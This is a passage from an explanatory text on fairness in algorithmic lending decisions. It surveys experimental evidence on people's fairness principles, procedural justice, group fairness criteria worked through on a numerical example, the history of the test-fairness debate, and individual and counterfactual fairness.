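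The Chinese result may be partly an artefact of the design. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that many Chinese participants are reluctant to change the starting split, whether or not they think it is fair. If that split is all or nothing, leaving it alone looks like a preference for inequality. They gave students at elite universities in China and France a starting split of either 12 to 0 or 7 to 5. The Chinese students left the split alone more often than the French students in both cases. The Chinese students who did change it clearly distinguished luck from performance, and when the split started at 12 to 0, they gave the loser about as much as French students did.

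A convinced libertarian would also leave both splits alone, so excluding students who did so may remove some real libertarians. Belguise and colleagues argue that libertarian views don't explain the pattern, and survey evidence supports them. *Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025) describes a study in which people in China rated hard work and talent as much fairer sources of inequality than luck. But NHH's *Fair or Unfair?* reports that when more than 6,000 adults could share one child's prize with another child, 62% in Norway equalised fully, compared with only 19% in Shanghai. There is probably a real difference in principle as well as a reluctance to intervene, but nobody has yet measured how large each is.

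### Business students and narrow wins

National averages can also hide the views of the people who make the decisions. Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, ran the spectator experiment with 271 MBA students at Cornell University. When a coin flip had decided the winner, the students chose an average Gini of 0.43, compared with 0.29 in four samples of the American public. When performance had decided it, the students averaged 0.61 and the public 0.57. Waste hardly affects the American public's choices, but it raised the students' Gini by 0.21, about as much as deciding the winner by performance instead of luck.

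Of the students, 22.6% counted as meritocrats, 23.2% as libertarians and 9.9% as egalitarians. The remaining 44.3% fitted none of the three views. Many of them redistributed more after a coin flip than after a contest but still left the lucky worker with more. In the American and Norwegian samples, only 13% of spectators fell outside the three views, so these views describe the public fairly well but are a poor description of these future managers. If a lender's managers resemble these students, the managers' intuitions are a poor guide to what borrowers will find fair.

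Even people who say they believe in merit may not want rewards to be proportional to performance, which Adams's formula requires. NHH's *Fairness in Winner-Takes-All Competitions* (2026) reports experiments with more than 7,000 Americans. Participants widely accepted that the winner took everything, even after a very narrow win, and the margin made only a modest difference. This matters for any decision with a threshold. For example, a lender that accepts one applicant and refuses another because they fall just on either side of the cut-off is treating nearly identical people very differently, and the merit principle as many Americans apply it would not rule that out.

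### Scales for equality and proportionality

A questionnaire can measure how strongly one person holds each principle, whereas the spectator experiment sorts a population into types, which makes the principles seem mutually exclusive. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the standard survey for moral foundations theory, has measured support for equality and proportionality on separate scales since Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised it in 2023. One statement on the equality scale is that the world would be better if everyone made the same amount of money, and one on the proportionality scale is that a worker's effort should affect the size of their raise.

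Data from 25 populations supported splitting fairness into equality and proportionality. Answers to the two sets of statements formed separate scales, so a person can score high on both. Americans on the left tend to score higher on equality, and those on the right on proportionality. The questionnaire's original fairness scale combined the two, which made this difference harder to see.

The statements are general, however, and people give nothing up by agreeing with one. A high proportionality score doesn't show whether a person would count a steady salary as merit or as good fortune. Finding that out requires asking about the particular lending decision.

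### Talent, the hard case

Most real advantages come from neither pure luck nor pure effort. Talent is the most obvious example. Most people who object to rewards for luck don't object to rewards for talent, which is inconsistent, because nobody chooses to be born with a good memory.

*The talent paradox* (NHH, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Björn Bartling and colleagues. In a large survey, Americans accepted inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after the researchers accounted for how much control respondents thought people had over each. An experiment suggested that once someone has acted on their talent, people see the results as belonging to that person, even though the person did nothing to earn the talent itself. Participants made no distinction between uncontrollable advantages that came from a personal characteristic and those that came from an impersonal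 one.

If that is right, many people who look like meritocrats are partly applying the entitlement principle. They ask whose action produced the result, but not where the ability to act came from. They are less accepting of other unearned advantages. *Silver Spoons and Scales of Justice* (Lu, 2024) found that American spectators strongly disliked inequality that came from parents passing on wealth. In the experiment reported in *Preferences for redistributive justice* (Chanel, Luchini and colleagues, 2025), the most common position was to compensate people for their social circumstances and unavoidable luck, but not for differences in effort or the results of gambles they chose to take.

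People judge innate talent and money from parents differently, even though both are equally unearned. A talented engineer's salary and a cheque from a rich father may lower the chance of default by the same amount, but many people would accept the salary as a reason to approve a loan and resent the cheque being used as one. A test based only on who would repay would treat the two applicants the same.

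### Fair procedures

In the spectator experiments, both the lottery and the contest are honest, so nobody has grounds to complain about how the result was reached. Outside these experiments, people often complain about that. In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker staged mock disputes to study how people judge procedures. In some disputes, each side presented its own case. In others, an investigator working for the judge gathered the evidence. Participants thought it fairer when each side presented its own case, even if they lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will let someone else decide as long as they control what the decision-maker hears. Researchers now call this control *voice*.

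Thibaut and Walker thought people value voice because it helps them get a fair result. In a 1988 book, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler added that a respectful hearing shows people that the group values them, which matters to them whatever the result. In 1990, Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published an experiment that separated the two explanations. Students had to work towards a target. Some could comment before the experimenter set it, some could comment only after it was final, and some could not comment at all. Those who spoke too late to change anything still judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke did. Those who spoke in time judged it fairer still, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

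Voice is only one part of a fair procedure. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules that people use to judge one:

- *Consistency*: the same procedure applies to everyone, and doesn't change from week to week.
- *Bias suppression*: the decision-maker has no personal stake and no prejudice.
- *Accuracy*: the decision relies on good information.
- *Correctability*: people can appeal, and someone can reverse a mistake.
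- *Representativeness*: the procedure takes account of the concerns of the people it affects.
- *Ethicality*: it doesn't involve deception, bribery or needless prying.

A lender's model can do very well on the first rule because it applies the same calculation to every file. It can still fail on correctability if a refused applicant has no way to fix an error in her credit record, and no rate in the confusion matrix measures this.

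Lind and Tyler's explanation for why a fair procedure makes a bad result easier to accept is that it shows respect. Another is that people often don't know what others received, so they use the procedure as a clue to whether their own result was fair. In 1997 Kees van den Bos, Lind and colleagues found that having a voice affected how people judged their outcome mainly when they didn't know how another participant had done. When they did know, the comparison mattered more. A refused borrower normally knows how the bank treated her but not how it treated anyone else, so a courteous explanation may satisfy her until she learns that her group's false positive rate is four times as high as another group's.

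If people feel better after commenting on a decision that nobody will change, a lender could raise its fairness ratings with a complaints form that no one reads. So although procedural research supports giving applicants a hearing and an appeal, it doesn't support treating their satisfaction as proof that the decisions are fair.

### What to settle before choosing a criterion

People who share a fairness principle can still disagree about a case, because the verdict also depends on the facts. The most important facts are what the decision divides, what people are responsible for, and who is compared with whom.

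Whether the lender from the first section divides things fairly between the two groups may depend on what is being divided. Group A gets 500 loans to group B's 800, but it also bears 100 of the 140 mistakes in which the lender wrongly refuses someone. A loan can also harm the person who gets it, since the 100 people in group A who default may end up worse off than if the lender had turned them down. Deutsch's work suggests that people will judge by merit if they see the loan as a business deal and by need if they see it as help, so if a survey doesn't describe the loan's purpose, respondents have to assume one.

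Responsibility is harder to determine, because the recorded outcome is the same whether a borrower defaulted after overspending or after falling ill. Half of group A would default compared with a fifth of group B, and a meritocrat's view of that difference will depend on whether they attribute it to choices or to circumstances such as low pay. In the 60-country data, people's principles were uncorrelated with their beliefs about the causes of inequality, so one can't be inferred from the other.

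People also reason badly from incomplete information. Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden show that meritocrats who ignore the available evidence about performance often act like egalitarians, while those who give that evidence too much weight, because they forget how common luck is, act like libertarians. To avoid mistaking disagreements about facts for disagreements about values, researchers should therefore ask survey respondents what they believe causes default as well as what they think is fair.

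Fehr and Wu point out that institutions influence whom people compare themselves with by making some differences visible. A lender can prompt applicants to compare men with women by publishing refusal rates by sex, or to compare neighbourhoods by publishing them by district. Few applicants will mention a gap in false positive rates if nobody has calculated it, so a practitioner who wants to know which comparison people care about has to show them several.

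## Writing fairness as a comparison between groups

Most of the comparisons a lender could show people are *group criteria*. Each requires some rate to be the same in every protected group. The rate can be how often the tool flags people, how often it is wrong about them, or how often the people it flags would default. In the formulas below, G is a person's group. As before, Y = 1 means the person would default, and Ŷ = 1 means the tool flags them and the lender refuses the loan.

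### Equal rates of refusal

*Demographic parity* requires the tool to flag every group at the same rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The lender's tool fails this criterion because it flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B. The criterion matches the objection of someone who says the lender turns her group away more often. In practice, institutions usually tolerate some gap. *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness* (Lewis, 1979) describes American hiring guidelines from 1978, under which a selection procedure has an "adverse impact" if it selects any racial, ethnic or sex group at less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. The lender accepts 50% of group A and 80% of group B, a ratio of 0.625, so it would fail that standard too.

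To check demographic parity, an analyst needs only the decisions and each person's group. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say that many legal and professional frameworks adopt it because it works without reliable records of outcomes. But a tool can satisfy demographic parity without predicting anything. In their invented mortgage example, a third of experienced workers repay on time but only a tenth of young workers do. The bank's model selects 30% of each group for further consideration, but within each group it selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, which is no better than choosing at random.

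A lender could also meet demographic parity while screening one group less carefully than the other. Suppose it flags 200 people in each group, using the existing tool for group B and a lottery for group A. It would wrongly refuse 40 people in group B and about 100 in group A.

*Group Fairness Metrics* describes a variant called *conditional demographic parity*, which compares only people who share some feature W that justifies a difference:

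P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, G = B), for every value w

The standard illustration is graduate admissions at Berkeley, which accepted a smaller share of women than of men. Women had applied more often to programmes that rejected most applicants, and the gap largely disappeared when researchers compared men and women within programmes. The result depends on the choice of W. If the lender compares only people with the same income, it treats income differences between the groups as legitimate, and someone who blames those differences on discrimination will disagree.

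### Equal rates of error

The applicant from group A who would have repaid isn't asking for equal refusals. She wants people like her to face the same risk of a mistake in both groups. *Equalised odds* requires this for both kinds of mistake:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)
P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The first line compares false positive rates and the second compares false negative rates. The tool fails the criterion because its false positive rate is 20% in group A and 5% in group B, although its false negative rate is 20% in both.

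*Equal opportunity* keeps only the second line, so the tool passes, even though the applicant's complaint still stands. The computer scientists who named the criterion used Y = 1 for a good outcome, such as repaying a loan, so for them a false negative is a refusal of someone who would have repaid. The lender uses Y = 1 for default, so equal false negative rates mean only that the tool misses the same share of future defaulters in each group. If the lender swaps the labels, the criterion compares the shares of creditworthy people who get a loan, which are 80% in group A and 95% in group B, and the tool fails. Anyone interpreting a claim that a model satisfies equal opportunity therefore needs to know which outcome the modeller labelled as positive.

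Like demographic parity, equalised odds allows a lottery, as the mortgage example shows. Equal opportunity allows worse treatment than a lottery. With the lender's labels, a tool would pass if it flagged all 1,000 people in group A and exactly the 200 future defaulters in group B, because it would miss no defaulters in either group. Yet it would refuse every creditworthy person in group A. Checking either criterion requires outcome data for refused applicants as well as accepted ones.

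### Equal meaning of a flag or a score

The lender cares about what a flag tells it. *Predictive parity* requires every group to have the same positive predictive value:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The tool passes, because 80% of the people it flags in each group would default. *Sufficiency* also requires people who aren't flagged to default at the same rate in every group:

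P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, G = B)

Sufficiency holds when knowing a person's group adds no information about the outcome beyond what the prediction provides. The tool fails this criterion because, among accepted applicants, 100 of 500 in group A (20%) would default, compared with 40 of 800 in group B (5%). An investor who bought these loans would therefore want to know each borrower's group.

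The same idea applies to scores. According to Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, a score satisfies sufficiency if the people who have it experience the outcome at the same rate in both groups. *Calibration within groups* further requires the score to equal that rate. With S for the score, this means

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B) = s, for every score s

If 80% of people with a score of 0.6 defaulted in each group, the score would understate the risk but would correspond to the same risk in every group. It would satisfy sufficiency but not calibration, and relabelling it as 0.8 would make it calibrated.

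You can't tell from the flags alone whether the lender's scores are calibrated. Suppose flagged people in both groups have a score of 0.8, while everyone else has 0.2 in group A and 0.05 in group B. Every score is then correct, so the scores are calibrated within groups even though the flags fail sufficiency. The threshold puts group A's people with a 20% risk and group B's people with a 5% risk into the same unflagged category.

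Calibration also permits a model that uses no information about people except their group. A lender could give everyone in group A a score of 0.5 and everyone in group B a score of 0.2, which are the groups' base rates. Those scores are perfectly calibrated, and with a threshold of 0.4 the lender would refuse all of group A and none of group B. Predictive parity would be met if the tool still flagged 500 people in group A but only five in group B, four of whom would default, even though it would miss 196 of group B's 200 defaulters.

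To check predictive parity, an analyst needs outcomes only for the people the tool flags. Checking sufficiency or calibration requires outcomes for everyone, and calibration also requires enough people at each score.

| Criterion | What it compares | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share flagged | 50% | 20% | Fails |
| Equal opportunity | Share not flagged among future defaulters | 20% | 20% | Passes |
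| Equal opportunity with labels swapped | Share refused among people who would repay | 20% | 5% | Fails |
| Equalised odds | Both of the error rates above | 20%, 20% | 20%, 5% | Fails |
| Predictive parity | Share who would default among flagged people | 80% | 80% | Passes |
| Sufficiency of the flags | The rate above, and the same rate among unflagged people | 80%, 20% | 80%, 5% | Fails |
| Calibration within groups | Default rate at each score | Depends on the scores | Depends on the scores | Unknown |

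### The testing debate

Researchers who studied school and job tests worked out most of these criteria half a century ago. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces this research to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by larger employers and by institutions that receive federal money. That year, an examiner in Illinois found that Motorola had discriminated against Leon Myart, a black applicant, by using a five-minute screening test that took no account of disadvantage. The state's supreme court found that Myart had passed the test, so it did not decide whether the test was fair.

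T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first statistical definition of test bias in *Test Bias* (1966). The definition is based on the regression line that colleges use to predict grades from test scores. Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for anyone with a certain score, but black students with that score average 2.8. The test underpredicts their grades, so by this definition it is biased against them. If one line fits both groups, the test is unbiased. The rule resembles sufficiency, since it requires the same score to predict the same result in each group.

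Cleary applied her definition of bias to the Scholastic Aptitude Test at three integrated colleges. Colleges didn't always record race, so she also used class photographs and a list from the civil rights organisation NAACP to identify black students. At two colleges she found no significant difference between the regression lines for black and white students. At the third, the test predicted higher grades for black students than they achieved, so the bias was in their favour. Larger, later studies also found overprediction.

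Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that an institution can use an unbiased test unfairly. When a test predicts imperfectly and one group scores lower on average, few members of that group reach the cut-off, even if many would have succeeded. He proposed that institutions accept people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another would succeed, the acceptance rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. For the lender, the number accepted divided by the number who would repay should be the same in both groups. It is 500/500 in group A and 800/800 in group B, so the lender meets Thorndike's standard.

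In *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report for the American College Testing Program, Cole proposed what is now called equal opportunity. She argued that a person who could succeed deserves the same chance of selection whatever group they belong to. She also calculated how much the choice of rule would matter. In one hypothetical case, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. About 31% of the minority applicants and 50% of the majority applicants would succeed if selected, and one regression line fits both groups.

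| Rule | Minority applicants accepted | Majority applicants accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Same regression line for everyone | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Acceptances in proportion to successes | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Equal opportunity | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Fixed bonus for minority applicants | 20% | 20% |

The rules disagree most when the test is poor. Under the regression rule, a group whose results are hard to predict has few members admitted, because the best guess for each member stays close to the group's average and rarely reaches the cut-off. Cole thought this was wrong because the institution chose the test. In another of her cases, the regression rule admits no minority applicants, although 15.9% of them would succeed. Equal opportunity admits 17% of them, but the success rate among everyone admitted is 75%, compared with 81% under the regression rule.

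Some of that burden, which may seem small, falls on the people the rule is meant to help. Lewis, who worked on the selection of air traffic controllers, warned that a programme can meet Thorndike's rule and still select minority trainees who are much more likely to fail the course. The same could happen under equal opportunity.

Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that these ideas conflict. He expressed several definitions of fairness as the correlation a test score should have with group membership, and these definitions can require different correlations.

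- Cleary's regression rule requires a correlation of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 between score and group.
- Thorndike's rule requires 0.2.
- A third definition, close to equalised odds, requires 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- A fourth, close to demographic parity, requires 0.

The first three definitions agree only if the score predicts success perfectly or success is unrelated to group. As the test gets worse at predicting success, the regression rule requires the score to be more closely related to group, while the third definition requires it to be less so. If the correlation between score and success drops to 0.25, for example, the regression rule requires a correlation of 0.8 between score and group, and the third definition requires 0.05. If the correlation between score and success falls below 0.2, the regression rule can't hold, because it would require a correlation above 1. Thorndike's rule lies between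 the other two, but Darlington doubted that it would settle the matter, since "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody".

Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick reviewed the field in 1976, in a journal issue devoted to test fairness. They considered requiring groups to have equal error rates of both kinds, which is equalised odds, and requiring groups to have equal success rates among accepted applicants and among rejected applicants, which is sufficiency. They noticed that a rule about acceptance and success can conflict with the same rule restated in terms of rejection and failure. *Definition and measurement of selection bias*, a 2006 article, finds that this usually happens with Thorndike's rule. The lender's tool satisfies both versions only because it flags as many people in each group as would default. If it flagged half as many, 250 in group A and 100 in group B, the ratio of flags to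 defaults would still be one half in both groups, but the ratio of acceptances to repayments would be 750/500, or 1.5, in group A and 900/800, or 1.125, in group B.

Petersen and Novick concluded that group parity was unworkable and could even justify the discrimination it was supposed to correct. They preferred that institutions state how much they value each possible result, including reducing disadvantage, and then maximise the expected total value. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick rejected equalised odds because they wrongly thought it required equal base rates.

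### Why the debate faded

Work on mathematical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped almost immediately after 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this mainly to the lack of a clear way to choose between competing definitions. By then, several of the researchers involved had recognised that the choice depended on values. Robert Linn, who had introduced predictive parity in 1973 without endorsing it, wrote that values were implicit in the models and needed explicit attention. Statisticians could show what followed from each definition, but they had no special authority to say whether a college should give more weight to its obligations to applicants or to its graduation rate.

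The courts and Congress didn't settle the question either. In 1981 the US Employment Service began ranking job applicants against others of their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. It attracted little notice at first, then became highly controversial, and Congress banned it in 1991.

Test developers meanwhile began using their own data to check whether individual test items were biased. An item shows *differential item functioning* if people of equal ability but from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Developers usually measure ability by the score on the whole test, so they don't need to wait for college grades. The method became standard, but it doesn't replace the group criteria. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, show that a test can measure ability in the same way in two groups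 and still produce different error rates. If one group has higher ability on average, a larger share of its qualified members pass, because they are more likely to be well above the required level.

Cole wrote in 2001 that decades of research had produced no analysis that could show unequivocally that a test is fair. The testing profession now takes a broader view. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a handbook for the field, treats fairness as a concern at every stage, from designing a test to using its results.

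### The return in machine learning

Computer scientists took up the question again in the 2010s, when banks, employers and courts were using predictive models. In 2012 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues discussed demographic parity, largely to argue that it isn't enough, and proposed instead that similar individuals should be treated similarly. In 2016 Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro introduced equalised odds and equal opportunity under those names. The same year, a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, made the conflict between criteria famous.

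Hutchinson and Mitchell match fairness criteria from machine learning to older ones from testing. Equal opportunity is Cole's rule, predictive parity is Linn's, and equalised odds and sufficiency are the two pairs of conditions in Petersen and Novick's review. Thorndike's rule has no common counterpart in machine learning. The comparison also revives an old disagreement about whether fairness is a property of a test or of its use. Calibration describes the scores themselves, so it doesn't depend on the threshold, but the error rates and the share of people flagged do. A model that a developer advertises as fair at a threshold of 0.5 may therefore not be fair when a lender uses 0.3.

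Both the old and new criteria use only the group, the prediction and the outcome. Hardt and colleagues showed that two situations with different causes can produce the same values of all three, so no group criterion can distinguish them, even if one seems fair and the other doesn't. The psychologist Anne Anastasi similarly wrote in 1961 that a test score can't reveal the origin of the behaviour it reflects.

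### Biased records of outcomes

Every criterion except demographic parity depends on the recorded outcome, which may be wrong in ways that differ between groups. The usual example is a model meant to predict crime but trained on arrests.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two districts will commit a crime. Police patrol the first district more heavily and arrest 120 of its offenders, but only 60 in the second. They arrest nobody by mistake. A model that predicts arrests perfectly satisfies equalised odds, predictive parity and sufficiency when arrests are the measured outcome. Yet it flags 60% of the offenders in the first district and 30% in the second. A model that flagged exactly the 200 offenders in each district would appear to fail predictive parity, because police would arrest 60% of the people it flagged in the first district and only 30% in the second.

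Demographic parity would give the right answer here only because the two districts have the same true crime rate. If the rates differed, the accurate model would violate the criterion.

Researchers in testing had the same problem with college grades. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model*, a 1976 research memo, warns that the regression rule will make a fair test look unfair if the outcome measure is biased. *Sex Bias in Selection* (Dwyer and Wild, 1978) also challenges the assumption that grade averages are unbiased. Loan records can be biased too. If a bank's staff give customers from one group extra time to pay, fewer of those customers will appear in the data as defaulters. More data of the same kind won't correct the error, so the analyst has to find out how people made the records or measure the outcome another way.

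### Missing outcomes

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. In the running example, it would see that 20% of accepted applicants in group A default, compared with 5% in group B, and that it refuses 50% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B. It would not see whether the 700 people it refused would have repaid. It could therefore check demographic parity and the half of sufficiency that concerns accepted applicants, but not predictive parity or the false positive rate. This means it couldn't verify its best argument, that four out of five flagged applicants in each group would default.

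Because the lender doesn't know whether refused applicants would have repaid, the data are consistent with a large gap in false positive rates in either direction, or with none. In group A, 400 accepted people repaid. The group's false positive rate is zero if all 500 refused applicants would have defaulted, and 500/900, or 56%, if all of them would have repaid. For group B, the range is from zero to 200/960, or 21%.

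One solution is to accept some refused applicants at random. If the lender made loans to 50 of the 500 people it had flagged in group A, it would expect about 40 defaults, and it could then estimate the default rate among flagged applicants to within roughly 11 percentage points. The defaults would cost the lender money and could harm the borrowers. Many institutions instead assume that refused applicants resemble accepted ones with similar records. This is cheaper, but the assumption is doubtful if a loan officer refused people because of something that isn't in the data.

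### Small groups

Even complete and accurate records can mislead when a group is small. Lewis repeatedly simulated 1,000 test-takers, chose 100 at random to be the "minority", and compared the groups using Thorndike's rule, equal opportunity and predictive parity. The groups differed only by chance, but the measures still differed between them by up to about a sixth. None of the three rules was clearly more robust, so she found no statistical reason to prefer one.

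The problem gets worse as analysts divide people into smaller groups. In the artificial hiring data in *Group Fairness Metrics*, only 22 non-binary applicants had the highest test score, and the model selected five of them, or 23%. One more selection would have raised the rate to 27%. The problem appears sooner for criteria that use only part of each group's data. If group B had 50 applicants instead of 1,000, the share flagged would be calculated from all 50, but the false positive rate would be calculated from only the 40 who would repay, two of whom the tool would wrongly refuse.

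Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If an analyst makes 20 independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of showing a gap that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A stricter standard for each comparison reduces false alarms but makes real unfairness towards a small group harder to detect.

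## Writing fairness as a rule about individuals and causes

A lender must know which group each applicant belongs to in order to check a group criterion. But many people start from the idea that a fair lender shouldn't look at group membership. The failures of that rule led researchers to compare individuals with each other, and to ask what would have happened to the same person in a different group.

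### Leaving out the protected trait

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) describes a rule called *fairness through unawareness*, under which a model is fair as long as it doesn't use the protected trait as an input. The rule is appealing because a lender that never learns an applicant's group can't deliberately hold it against her, and anyone can check whether a model follows the rule by reading its list of inputs.

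But other inputs often reveal the trait anyway. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this redundant encoding. In redlining, for example, lenders refused whole neighbourhoods because most residents were poor or not white, so they did not need to ask about anyone's race. Dwork and colleagues also cite an informal study that predicted whether a man was gay from the sexual preferences of his male Facebook friends, so deleting his own stated preference would have hidden very little.

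Leaving out the trait can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if they belong to that race. If two drivers both have an aggressiveness of 2 and only the first belongs to that race, their tastes for red are 3 and 2. An insurer that looks only at the cars will charge the first driver more. If it also knows each driver's race, it can subtract the extra point and charge them the same.

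The missing information can also make a score less accurate for a group. Among the applicants whom the lender's tool doesn't flag, 20% of group A and 5% of group B would default. If the lender ignores group membership and has nothing else to tell these 1,300 people apart, it must give them all the same score, 140/1,300 or about 11%. This is too low for group A and too high for group B. If the lender sets interest rates by score, group B's borrowers will pay for some of group A's defaults.

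A more accurate score isn't always better for the people it describes, though. If the lender refused everyone with a score above 15%, it would refuse all of group A if the score used group membership, but half of them if it didn't. An article in UCLA Anderson Review describes a more general result, with the example of an algorithm that decides who needs medical care. If predictions from medical records alone have errors that are balanced between income groups, leaving out income group makes the results worse, however the designer weighs accuracy against fairness. If the errors are skewed towards one group, the effect depends on that weighting.

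### Treating similar people similarly

Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, which requires a model to treat people similarly if they are similar in the respects that matter for the decision. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) links this to Aristotle's view of justice as consistency. For a lender that either accepts or refuses people, the condition for every pair of applicants x and y is

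|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

Here p(x) is the probability that the lender refuses x, and d(x, y) is the distance between the two people, from 0 if they are alike for this purpose to 1 if they are completely different. The rule is a *Lipschitz condition*, which limits how fast the treatment can change as people become less alike. Dwork and colleagues let the decision be partly random, because a fixed cut-off accepts one person and refuses another who is almost identical.

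Suppose the lender measures the distance between two people by the difference in their estimated risk, and its scores are 0.8 for everyone it flags, 0.2 for the rest of group A and 0.05 for the rest of group B. It always refuses people who score 0.8 and never refuses people who score 0.2. The chances of refusal for these two scores differ by 1, but the distance between them is only 0.6, so the tool fails.

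The lender could satisfy the condition by refusing each person with a probability equal to their score. Both the expected number of people wrongly refused and the expected number of loans to people who default would then rise from 140 to 230. The lender could also satisfy the condition without changing any decisions, by multiplying every distance by 1/0.6 and capping the result at 1. People with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would then count as completely different. The condition does not determine which scale is right.

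The choice of what to compare matters even more. When distance is the difference in scores, the lottery refuses 50% of group A and 20% of group B on average. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in refusal rates their condition allows is the average distance you would have to move the members of one group to make it match the other. That distance is 0.3 here, equal to the lottery's gap, so the lottery produces the largest gap allowed.

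Someone who thinks group A defaults more because employers underpay its members might compare people by their rank within their own group instead. An applicant in the middle of group A would then be at distance 0 from one in the middle of group B, so the lender would have to give them the same chance of a loan. Doing this at every rank would equalize the groups' refusal rates. Dwork and colleagues point out that one philosophy behind affirmative action works this way, treating the strongest members of a disadvantaged group as similar to the strongest members of the other group.

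So the same formula can permit a gap of 30 percentage points or forbid any gap, depending on how distance is defined, and the moral question becomes which distance to choose. An analyst can't avoid that question by measuring how much two people's records differ. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young, obese person and an old, fit one, who look very different but may have a similar risk of stroke.

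Dwork and colleagues want a regulator or civil rights organisation to propose the distance, and want it to be public and open to revision. This would at least make the disagreement visible. Specifying the distance would also be a lot of work, since 2,000 applicants make almost two million pairs. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) mentions a proposal by Christina Ilvento to have a human arbiter judge similarity. But *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) points out that a lender who learns the distance for only a sample of pairs can't guarantee fairness for every pair, so the lender has to accept a weaker guarantee.

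### What would have happened in another group

Kusner and colleagues compare each person with a hypothetical version of themselves. A prediction satisfies *counterfactual fairness* if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. To work out what would have been different, the lender needs a causal model, a diagram of what affects what together with an equation for each effect. Kusner and colleagues give one for loans:

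```
Group ───────────────┐
Employer prejudice ──┼──► Employment ──► Default
Qualifications ──────┘
```

For an applicant in group A with recorded data x, the condition is

P(Ŷ(A) = 1 | X = x, G = A) = P(Ŷ(B) = 1 | X = x, G = A)

where Ŷ(B) is the prediction she would get if she had belonged to group B. Computing it takes three steps:

1. Use what the lender knows about her to estimate the hidden factors, here her qualifications and the employer's prejudice.
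2. Change her group in the model, but keep the hidden factors as they are.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on her group, including the prediction.

Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, and half of employers refuse to hire anyone from group A. Then 50 of every 100 people in group B have jobs, compared with 25 of every 100 in group A. The other 75 people in group A are 50 who are unqualified and 25 who are qualified but applied to a prejudiced employer. An unemployed applicant from group A would therefore have a one in three chance of having a job if she belonged to group B. If the tool flags everyone without a job, it is certain to flag her, but would have only a two in three chance of flagging her if she belonged to group B, so it isn't counterfactually fair.

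The tool fails even if group isn't one of its inputs. An auditor who changed only the group entry in her file would find no difference in the tool's output, because the file would still list her as unemployed.

A model is sure to pass if it uses only variables that group membership doesn't affect, such as qualifications in this diagram. The lender can't observe qualifications directly and would have to estimate them. The causal model has to describe how the inputs arise, but it doesn't need an equation for default. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the lender can learn to predict default from data in the usual way.

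Even a perfect prediction of default would fail counterfactual fairness, because group affects default through employment. A counterfactually fair lender might approve a qualified applicant who has no job because of prejudice and who will default. This seems a doubtful way to make up for the prejudice, since she would be left with a debt she can't pay.

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on survey data about 21,790 American law students. They predicted first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades, and assumed that race and sex affected all three. One counterfactually fair model estimated each student's underlying knowledge and used only that. Another used the part of each score that race and sex didn't explain. Their typical errors were only about 6% and 5% larger than those of a model that used all the data. The ordinary models failed the counterfactual fairness test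 for race but passed it for sex, which had little effect on scores. The researchers assumed their causal model was true when they ran these tests, so the results can't show whether it was.

#### Allowing some causal paths

This criterion rules out every effect of group on the prediction, including effects some people consider legitimate. *Path-specific* versions forbid only some of the causal paths from group to prediction. In the Berkeley admissions example from the previous section, a path-specific rule could allow sex to affect admission through an applicant's choice of programme, but not directly. The lender could likewise allow the path through employment and then use employment as an input.

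This makes the criterion more practical, but someone now has to decide which paths are fair. Conditional demographic parity requires the same kind of decision about which differences justify a gap. A causal diagram shows more clearly what is being decided, but it doesn't make the decision easier.

#### Objections to the causal model

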